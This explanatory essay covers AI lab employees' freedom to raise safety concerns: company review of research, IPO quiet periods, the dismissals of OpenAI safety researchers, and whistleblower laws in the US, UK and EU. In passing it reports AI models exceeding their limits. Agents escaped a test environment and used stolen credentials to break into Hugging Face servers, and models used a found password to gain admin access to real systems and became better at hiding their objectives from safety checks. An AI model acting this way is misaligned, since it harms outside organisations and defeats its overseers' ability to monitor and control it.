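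Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist the year before, and that the team's work covered disruption as well as benefits.

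Neither reply settles the matter. A team can publish more papers than ever and still leave out the unwelcome ones, as in the example of the 20 studies. Kwon's argument is a decent reason to publish proposals for helping displaced workers alongside a forecast of job losses, but a poor reason to withhold the forecast, which governments would need in order to act. However, the reports don't identify a particular finding that OpenAI suppressed. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and METR's *Tom Cunningham* notes that while at OpenAI he co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT. So the team did publish substantial work, and the dispute is about what else it could have published.

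Commercial pressure doesn't always favour good news about jobs. Anthropic's chief executive has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would suit it.

### When is review justified?

There are good reasons for some review. A paper on how models can help someone make a nerve agent should not include the instructions. A company that spent heavily on developing a training method can reasonably decline to give it to competitors, and colleagues who know the system may catch a mistaken warning before it frightens people. Banning review might also lead companies to hire fewer researchers who want to publish.

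Company review biases published research when reviewers would treat the same paper differently if its results were more flattering. Security staff should remove a nerve agent recipe whatever the paper concludes about the model's safety, but communications staff have no reason to soften a paper that makes the company look good. Review for reputation will therefore almost certainly distort the overall picture of the research, while review for dangerous details need not distort it much.

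It can be hard to tell, from outside a lab and sometimes from inside, whether the lab held back a paper to protect commercial secrets or its reputation. A test showing that a product is unsafe may also reveal how the product works, so a manager can truthfully call it commercially sensitive. Selective publication is an old problem in industry-funded science, so AI labs have reason to anticipate it. They could make it harder by publishing their review rules and reporting each year how many papers reviewers changed, delayed or refused, and why. If a lab reported that it had refused six of 20 papers, five of them to protect its reputation, readers would know to be suspicious even though the lab had revealed no secrets.

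### Did share offerings silence employees in 2026?

When a company prepares to sell shares to the public, US securities law restricts what it can say to promote them. The aim is to stop it from talking up the shares before investors have seen its accounts and risks. This is the "quiet period", although, as Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* sets out, it has three phases:

1. Before the company publicly files its prospectus, it may not offer its shares at all. An "offer" can include publicity designed to create interest in them.
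2. After filing, it may discuss the offering with investors and circulate a preliminary prospectus.
3. After trading begins, some requirements continue for 25 days.

That guide's author spent 13 years at investment banks but is not a lawyer. He discloses that he has about $485,000 invested in Anthropic. Most lab employees reveal less about their own stakes.

There are exceptions for ordinary factual news about the business and for a bare announcement of a planned offering. Anthropic (2026) used the second exception on 1 June, when it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the regulator and had not set a price or the number of shares, and named the rule that allowed the announcement. The company filed publicly on 26 October and began trading on 19 November, so the 25 days run until about 14 December.

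The restrictions apply to the company and its underwriters, the banks that help sell the shares, and not to a researcher posting a personal opinion. But a company makes its statements through its employees, so its lawyers may worry that a regulator would treat a senior employee's post as the company's own, even if the employee's profile says the views are personal. The lawyers could therefore ask staff to say less than the law allows.

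There appears to be no public report that Anthropic or OpenAI restricted employees' posts because of a share offering in 2026, and the available evidence suggests they did not. In September, during the strictest phase, Evan Hubinger posted his warning that AI could kill everyone. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems. Anthropic publicly answered Jacob Coxon's criticism by pointing to its safety testing and scaling policy, according to City AM.

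These posts can't show that nobody felt pressure, because a draft deleted on a lawyer's private advice would leave no more trace than an abandoned paper. But this law is concerned with statements that could help sell shares, and warnings of human extinction are unlikely to do that. Lawyers would worry more about an employee who promised that the next model would double revenue. If the quiet period does bias what staff say, it should discourage boasting about the company more than warnings about AI.

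OpenAI is a weaker test because its IPO has slipped towards 2027 and it is unclear how far its preparations have gone. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described a change in both companies' public messages, but not restrictions on staff.

The rules don't always keep executives quiet either. Elon Musk posted details of a deal between Anthropic and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, during an IPO quiet period (Campbell, *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*).

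### What must a prospectus reveal?

Company lawyers may ask a researcher to remove an alarming sentence from a paper, but they have good reason to include such warnings in a prospectus. Omitting a material risk (one that a reasonable investor would consider important) exposes the company to lawsuits. The lawyers still choose the wording. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI might describe the possible end of civilisation, and included its own draft of the warning.

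The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus contains about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The section reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

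According to Nolan, the prospectus also warns that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Because the models do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, a misaligned one could undermine the work meant to detect it. A communications department would probably not volunteer this in an advertisement.

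But a legal duty to mention a risk doesn't ensure a clear account of it. At 250 words a minute, the risk section would take more than four and a half hours to read, and Mowshowitz complains that much of the filing is repetitive boilerplate. Some of what it disclosed wasn't new, since the press had already covered models breaking out of tests by September. The duty is owed to investors, so the filing need not mention a harm that falls entirely on other people and costs the company nothing. OpenAI doesn't have to publish anything comparable as long as it stays private.

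Anthropic warned investors that "statements by our executives" could also lead to political backlash. According to Stanciuc, this could include investigations, or worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas. Shareholders now have a documented financial reason to want Anthropic's executives to say less, although the company told them that it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

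## What has happened to employees who raised safety concerns?

The invented employee's 2% chance of dismissal was a guess, and the real cases are too few and too disputed to provide a better estimate. Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed at least five people who had raised concerns about safety or security. Each time, it said the concerns were not the reason, and has not published its evidence for any of the dismissals.

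### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. By his own account, he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. Aschenbrenner says, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for going to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

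OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Two months later, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about preparing for artificial general intelligence, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He called this normal practice at OpenAI. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a passage about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

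Aschenbrenner also says that someone at OpenAI told him "this is a firing and not a warning" because of his memo to the board. If that is accurate, he would normally have received only a warning for sharing the document, and he was fired for writing to the board. But he is the only source for the remark, and OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

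He says that before the dismissal, interviewers questioned him at length about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he did when the board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. A leak investigator might ask about loyalty to look for a motive, but the reason for asking about his views on safety is less obvious.

OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaking at the same time, and he is not known to have sent the board anything. This favours OpenAI, because the company may simply have been punishing leaks. But Izmailov might have received only a warning if he had been investigated alone, and outsiders have no way of telling.

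Neither the memo nor the brainstorming document is public, so outsiders can't judge whether the passage about 2027 was a secret. Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm when he gave the interview, so he had reason to want attention, although a fund manager would not usually want to publicize being fired for leaking.

### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister was the vice president in charge of OpenAI's product policy team, which wrote rules for how people may use its products. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that she had opposed "adult mode", a planned version of ChatGPT that would produce erotica for adults. She had told colleagues that it could harm users, that OpenAI could not reliably keep it away from teenagers, and that the company's defences against child sexual exploitation material were not good enough.

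OpenAI dismissed her in January, after a leave of absence, for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to a summary of the *Journal*'s report by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

Aschenbrenner agrees that he shared a document but disputes that it mattered. Beiermeister denies the misconduct altogether. Outsiders don't know whether she discriminated against anyone, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed an executive who had behaved the same way but supported adult mode. Proof that she discriminated would not settle the second question, and her managers may have honestly believed that she had even if she hadn't.

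No document from the case is public, and it isn't known what the complaint described, who investigated it, or whether it came before or after she objected to the product. OpenAI has a better excuse for secrecy here than in a case about leaking, because publishing its findings would also expose the male colleague. The strongest reason for suspicion is that she was resisting something Altman had publicly promised customers. That gives OpenAI a motive for firing her but doesn't show that this was why it did, since executives often lose arguments about products without losing their jobs.

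### Balesni, Korbak and Wang

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the company's test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days of access, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

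About five weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had both worked on the company's investigation of the break-in. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up, according to the letter the three later wrote. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading labs signed an open letter in July calling for pacing.

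The *Journal* broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI said at first that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Each of them later described a more specific conversation:

| | Connection to outsiders | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
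| Korbak | METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | None mentioned in the reason she was given | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him this in a meeting, without giving details or anything in writing, and that a security guard then walked him out. Wang said she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

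On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Much of it concerns monitorability, people's ability to tell what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out. On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that made the model harder to monitor. The three denied being the article's source or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

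Some of their defences are weaker than a flat denial. They wrote that Korbak *believed* he was acting within OpenAI's policies and norms, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". So Balesni did share materials, and the dispute may be about who decides which details are sensitive. Aschenbrenner had offered almost the same defence two years earlier.

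### What did OpenAI say?

OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said that the violations were a significant breach of trust and went beyond what the researchers had revealed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

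The company also gave journalists an internal memo by an unnamed research leader. In it, the leader praised the three for their work on safety, agreed with their recommendations and repeated that OpenAI did not punish people for speaking out. The memo shows what OpenAI told its staff, but it contains no evidence about what the three did. OpenAI kept the findings of its investigation private.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three fired researchers had broken. An employer can have good reasons to hold back, since details could reveal the information it wanted to protect and a specific accusation against a named person invites a lawsuit. But OpenAI could have named the policies without revealing that information.

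The two accounts conflict most clearly over why OpenAI dismissed Korbak. He says his managers dismissed him over his contact with METR, but OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Forlini's questions. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Perhaps a manager gave Korbak only part of the reason. If OpenAI had written a dismissal letter, it would have resolved this.

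They also disagree about how clear the policies were. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time". If so, OpenAI is unlikely to have had a clear policy for every message Korbak sent to METR. This also makes it harder for the researchers to show they followed the rules.

### What has come out since mid-October?

According to later reports, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

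Disappearing messages are poor evidence of a leak, because people who care about privacy use them for ordinary conversation. Suppose OpenAI initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular researcher leaked, and that 95% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers would turn the feature on. Finding it turned on should raise the company's estimate only from 10% to 15%. OpenAI may have had other evidence. The feature may also have deleted messages that would clear the researchers.

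The dismissals that autumn followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer who, Free Press Journal reports, was accused of bugging an executive meeting room. This gave OpenAI some reason to be nervous. A company that thinks it has just found a spy may treat secret conversations more severely, even among people it likes.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They requested a response by 13 November. The letter could not compel an answer, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

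The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

### Why can outsiders rarely settle these cases?

Confidentiality rules at AI labs are broad, and many people break them. Telling a spouse when a model will launch probably breaks them, as does describing a bug to a friend at another lab. Managers usually ignore these violations or never hear of them. A company that wants to get rid of a critic can therefore often find a real violation to cite.

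A company's stated reason for firing an employee who raised safety concerns can be true whether or not the company cares about the criticism. Selective enforcement means punishing some people for things that others do freely. An outsider can't distinguish it from ordinary enforcement by looking at one dismissal, without knowing how the company treated everyone else.

An invented example shows why it matters to compare dismissed critics with other employees who broke the same rule. A lab has 1,000 employees, and 600 of them break a confidentiality rule in a given year. One employee in ten criticises the company publicly, and critics break the rule as often as their colleagues, so 60 of the 600 are critics. The lab dismisses three rule-breakers, all of them critics. If it had chosen them without regard to their views, the chance of all three being critics would be about one in a thousand.

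That would be less damning than it looks if the lab had been worried about leaks to outside safety groups, and so had investigated only the 30 rule-breakers who talked to those groups regularly. People who do that are often critics. If 20 of the 30 were, the chance that all three dismissed employees would be critics is 28%, which is unremarkable.

All three researchers in the October case had posted publicly in September in favour of pacing or about safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether that is suspicious, because they don't know which employees OpenAI investigated or what it found on other employees' phones, if it checked any.

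Motives can also be mixed. A manager may sincerely object to a leak and also be less forgiving because the leaker has been a nuisance. Even the manager may not know whether someone who had done the same thing but never criticised the company would have been dismissed.

The people who could explain a dismissal are often not free to do so. A dismissed researcher might want to publish the document they shared to show that it was harmless, but the confidentiality agreement forbids that too. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he had no firm opinion on the October dismissals because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom.

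### What evidence would help?

Some kinds of evidence could show whether a company's stated reason was a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one.

| Evidence | Points to ordinary enforcement | Points to a pretext | What is public about October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | They name an act and a rule, and stay the same | They are vague, or change later | Korbak says he got nothing in writing |
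| Comparable cases | Uncritical staff lost their jobs for the same act | Uncritical staff got a warning or nothing | None |
| Timing | The investigation began after a leak | It began after the criticism, with no leak to explain it | Not the date it began |
| Who decided | Someone the employee had not criticised | A manager the employee had criticised | Not who made the decision |

The most useful evidence is how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. Most of the suspicion would go away if the company could show, with names removed, that it had dismissed ten of them and that none of the ten had criticised it. If it had let ten off with a warning, its denials would be hard to believe.

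Written reasons matter mostly because a company can't easily revise them. A manager who writes "you sent this file to this person on 14 August, contrary to this rule" gives the employee a specific claim to refute. A company hiding its motive would be likely to give only a general reason, but so would one with a cautious legal department. The vagueness in October is therefore only mild evidence against OpenAI.

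Outsiders can see the timing of a dismissal most easily, and they tend to give it too much weight. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators. They argue that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it.

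The contradiction is only partial, because a company can give an auditor official access and still forbid its accountants to send the auditor files on their own initiative. The argument is much stronger for Korbak, because he was part of the official access. The timing also fits an innocent explanation, in which OpenAI began looking for a leaker after *The Information*'s article of 1 September and finished four weeks later. Knowing when the investigation began would help show which explanation is right, and OpenAI could publish that date without revealing anything sensitive. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they too favored one side before the facts were known.

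On the public evidence, Korbak's dismissal is the hardest of the three for OpenAI to explain, because he says he was fired for talking to an organisation when talking to it was his job. Wang's supposed offence sounds trivial if her account is complete, which OpenAI disputes. The evidence justifies asking for an investigation by someone who can see the files and does not work for Altman, though it does not establish a pretext. A court might also see the files, although Bullock doubted that the law protects employees who share information with private safety groups.

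### Staff who criticised their employers and kept their jobs

Many employees have criticised their labs in public without being dismissed. OpenAI staff openly attacked Greg Brockman's political donation, and he dropped his plans for another. Several Anthropic researchers endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning while still working there. Curi describes researchers who have repeatedly clashed with company strategy, and one person close to the Trump administration complained to her that these researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

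These cases show that labs do not dismiss everyone who complains. OpenAI dismissed three employees, but many more favoured slowing down.

These examples are much weaker evidence that criticism is safe. The researchers in Curi's article are scarce and expensive to replace, and a programme manager or a new recruit can't count on the same tolerance. Most of the researchers also expressed opinions rather than disclosing information. An employee can call a donation a mistake without using confidential information, but may need to describe a model's tests to say that they were inadequate. The October dismissals concerned information, so employees can't infer much from the tolerance of opinions about what would happen if they passed on a worrying test result.

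A company can also discourage a thousand people by dismissing one of them, particularly if that person is an organiser. Nor does still having a job show that it is secure. In mid-September, a list of employees who had spoken out and kept their jobs would have included Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

Employees can also keep their jobs without anyone listening to their concerns. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to *New York Times* reporting that the House members cited. OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it replied to an earlier congressional letter in August.

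### What is the effect on colleagues?

A dismissal can have a chilling effect, making hundreds of other people less willing to speak. The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Wang put it more bluntly on X: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

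If three colleagues lose their jobs and the hypothetical employee raises their estimate of their own chance of dismissal from 2% to 6%, their expected loss rises from $40,000 to $120,000. The employee can reach the higher estimate without learning whether the colleagues deserved to be dismissed, just by thinking they might be treated the same way.

The dismissal could make staff less open with evaluators whether or not it was retaliation. A company that dismisses people for leaking wants its staff to leak less, and is entitled to. The harm comes from staff not knowing what the offence was. If OpenAI had said that someone sent model designs to an outsider over Signal, an employee who had never done that could keep answering METR's questions. If employees know only that METR's main technical contact lost his job over "sensitive information", their safest course is to answer as briefly as possible.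 METR would then learn less, even with the same official access.

There is little direct evidence of how large the effect has been. The main witnesses are the three researchers, who had left by then and were relying on what former colleagues told them. They also had an interest in showing that their dismissal did wider harm. OpenAI says it has always encouraged people to raise concerns. Comparing how many concerns staff raised internally in the months before and after October would be more informative than either claim, though a drop could also mean that the company had fixed some problems.

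OpenAI could reduce the fear by giving its remaining staff examples of what they may discuss with METR without asking first.

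## What does the law protect?

Whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing workers who report certain problems to certain people. In the United States, the problem usually has to be a breach of the law, and the worker has to report it to a manager or a public official. A US lab employee who warns the public about a danger that breaks no law has almost no protection. British and European law give workers more protection.

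### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses. They wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

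Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Seven signatories gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Neel Nanda. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, so Nanda, at DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

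The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
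4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the letter on X. He found its spirit sensible but thought that releasing a frontier lab's confidential information could be dangerous, even with good intentions. He believed the signatories were asking for safety staff to be free to release such information on their own judgement. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those colleagues might later go public.

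His prediction about meetings identifies a real harm, since safety staff can't warn anyone about plans they never hear of. His main objection is a little unfair to the letter's signatories, who accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process. But they also wrote that employees should stay free to go to the public until such a process existed. By their account no company had one, so the requirement to try it first would not have applied straight away.

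The journalist Casey Newton complained that the signatories gave few details of what they had seen. The letter names no model, failed test or incident, so readers could not judge how serious the problems were. The signatories could reply that their confidentiality agreements forbade those details, which was the problem they were objecting to. But the public still had to take the need for more openness on trust, which made the argument awkward.

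### How the main laws compare

Whistleblower laws differ mainly in whom they cover, what those people may report and to whom, and what remedies the laws provide if the employer retaliates.

| Law | Who | What | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Anyone with information | Possible securities violations | The securities regulator | Fines on the company; double back pay for employees who suffer retaliation |
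| California, general law | Employees | Violations of law | Managers and public bodies | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for certain safety risks | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Managers, some colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Court orders, legal fees, a heavy burden of proof on the company |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; specific dangers to the public | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
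| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Lawbreaking; danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer, listed regulators, sometimes the public | Compensation with no upper limit |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer, authorities, sometimes the public | National remedies; the employer must justify its action |

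### US securities and labour law

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones.

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC under this rule. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up whistleblower awards, which are worth 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects in large cases, and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to report, and pointed to changes it had already made to its exit terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI.

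Securities law protects investors, so a model that might kill people doesn't in itself violate it. But a company may violate it by telling investors that its safety tests are sound when its staff know they aren't. Since Anthropic's IPO, its employees have been covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, even if they report it only to a supervisor. An employee who reasonably believes that a statement about safety in Anthropic's prospectus misleads investors can therefore report it with some protection.

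US labour law protects most employees below management level when they act together over pay and working conditions. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled, in a case about the Michigan hospital McLaren Macomb, that an employer breaks the law just by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that restrict those rights. The ruling helps people who want to discuss their severance terms or a colleague's dismissal. It does much less for someone who wants to describe a dangerous model, and nothing for managers. The board had allowed similar terms in 2020, and in February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew guidance that interpreted the 2023 ruling broadly. Someone leaving a lab would be unwise to rely on the ruling without a lawyer's advice.

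### California's general law and SB 53

Many lab employees work in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (as published by FindLaw) protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. It also protects an employee whose employer suspects they are about to make such a report. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it does not stop employers from acting against employees who disclose confidential trade secrets.

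That exception could matter a great deal at a company that regards most of its test results as trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly offsets it. The act gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect people who reveal a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law, either.

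California partly closed the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act protects employees in two ways.

Any employee may report a violation of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it prohibits them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee who knows such a statement is false can now report it to the authorities, which no earlier law clearly allowed.

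"Covered employees" may also report a danger that breaks no law. They are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a catastrophic risk. According to the definitions on FindLaw, that means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

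- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

These limits exclude many serious harms. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would be too small to qualify. A model expected to cause 100 separate incidents with five deaths each would also fall outside the definition, despite the total of 500 deaths. A huge cyberattack would be excluded too if a person directed the model to carry it out. The harms to teenagers that Ryan Beiermeister reportedly warned of at OpenAI would not count as catastrophic risks either.

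It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report. Labs often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models, but neither protection covers contractors unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

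Employees may not know whether their employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since, but labs rarely publish how much computing power they use.

The strongest part of SB 53 is its burden of proof, which appears in the retaliation section on FindLaw. An employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This gives the company a reason to produce records of how it treated other staff, which outsiders rarely see. A judge can also issue a temporary order before the trial, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues in deciding whether to issue one.

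The penalty for retaliation is much weaker. SB 53 keeps the general maximum of $10,000, which is about ten minutes' revenue for the smallest company the law classifies as large. A lawsuit for lost pay would cost a lab far more than the penalty.

### Did late amendments weaken SB 53?

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and every employee. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited this to employees in safety roles. The California Legislature's analysis of the changes also lists the removal of contractors.

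It is less clear who asked for the amendments. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details, and the legislature released no correspondence with his office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about trade secrets and about employees using the protections unfairly. He also thought protecting too many people would invite abuse. That concern is reasonable for reports to newspapers but much weaker for confidential reports to an attorney general.

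SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger arising from a foreseeable risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. They don't have to be right, as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief. They can also report violations of SB 53 before anyone is hurt. The newspaper is therefore wrong to claim that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require injury, death or damage, but that definition determines which employees are covered, according to their job, rather than what they may report.

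The final law is narrow compared with others, as the newspaper says. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover safety hazards without a threshold of 50 casualties. New York already had a law protecting reports about lawful safety practices, though Wiener called SB 53 the first he knew of.

### New York and Illinois

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers removed the whistleblower protections that were in its first draft, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The removal matters less than it might seem because the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, leaves rights under other laws intact, and New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53.

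That general law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, covers workers in every industry, including former employees and individual contractors. They may report any practice they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. The text is on the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* page.

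New York's law has two drawbacks. First, workers must usually try to tell a supervisor, and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would conceal evidence or already knows and won't act. Second, an employer can defend itself by showing that it had other grounds for the dismissal, and section 740 does not require the clear and convincing evidence that SB 53 does.

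The RAISE Act will indirectly give employees more to report. It makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks unlawful and creates a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to a state office.

Illinois copied California more closely. Its law, signed in July 2026, uses the same idea of a covered employee and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits. Lawmakers also amended the state's general whistleblower law to protect people who report violations in good faith (BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

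### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who make a report that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. For example, the report may show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if no one has broken the law. A contract term is void if it would prevent a protected report, and this rule applies to Google DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause.

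British law can also protect a report to the public, but the conditions are strict. Workers must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Normally they must also have already raised the matter with their employer or a listed regulator, or reasonably fear that doing so would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The rules are looser for exceptionally serious failures.

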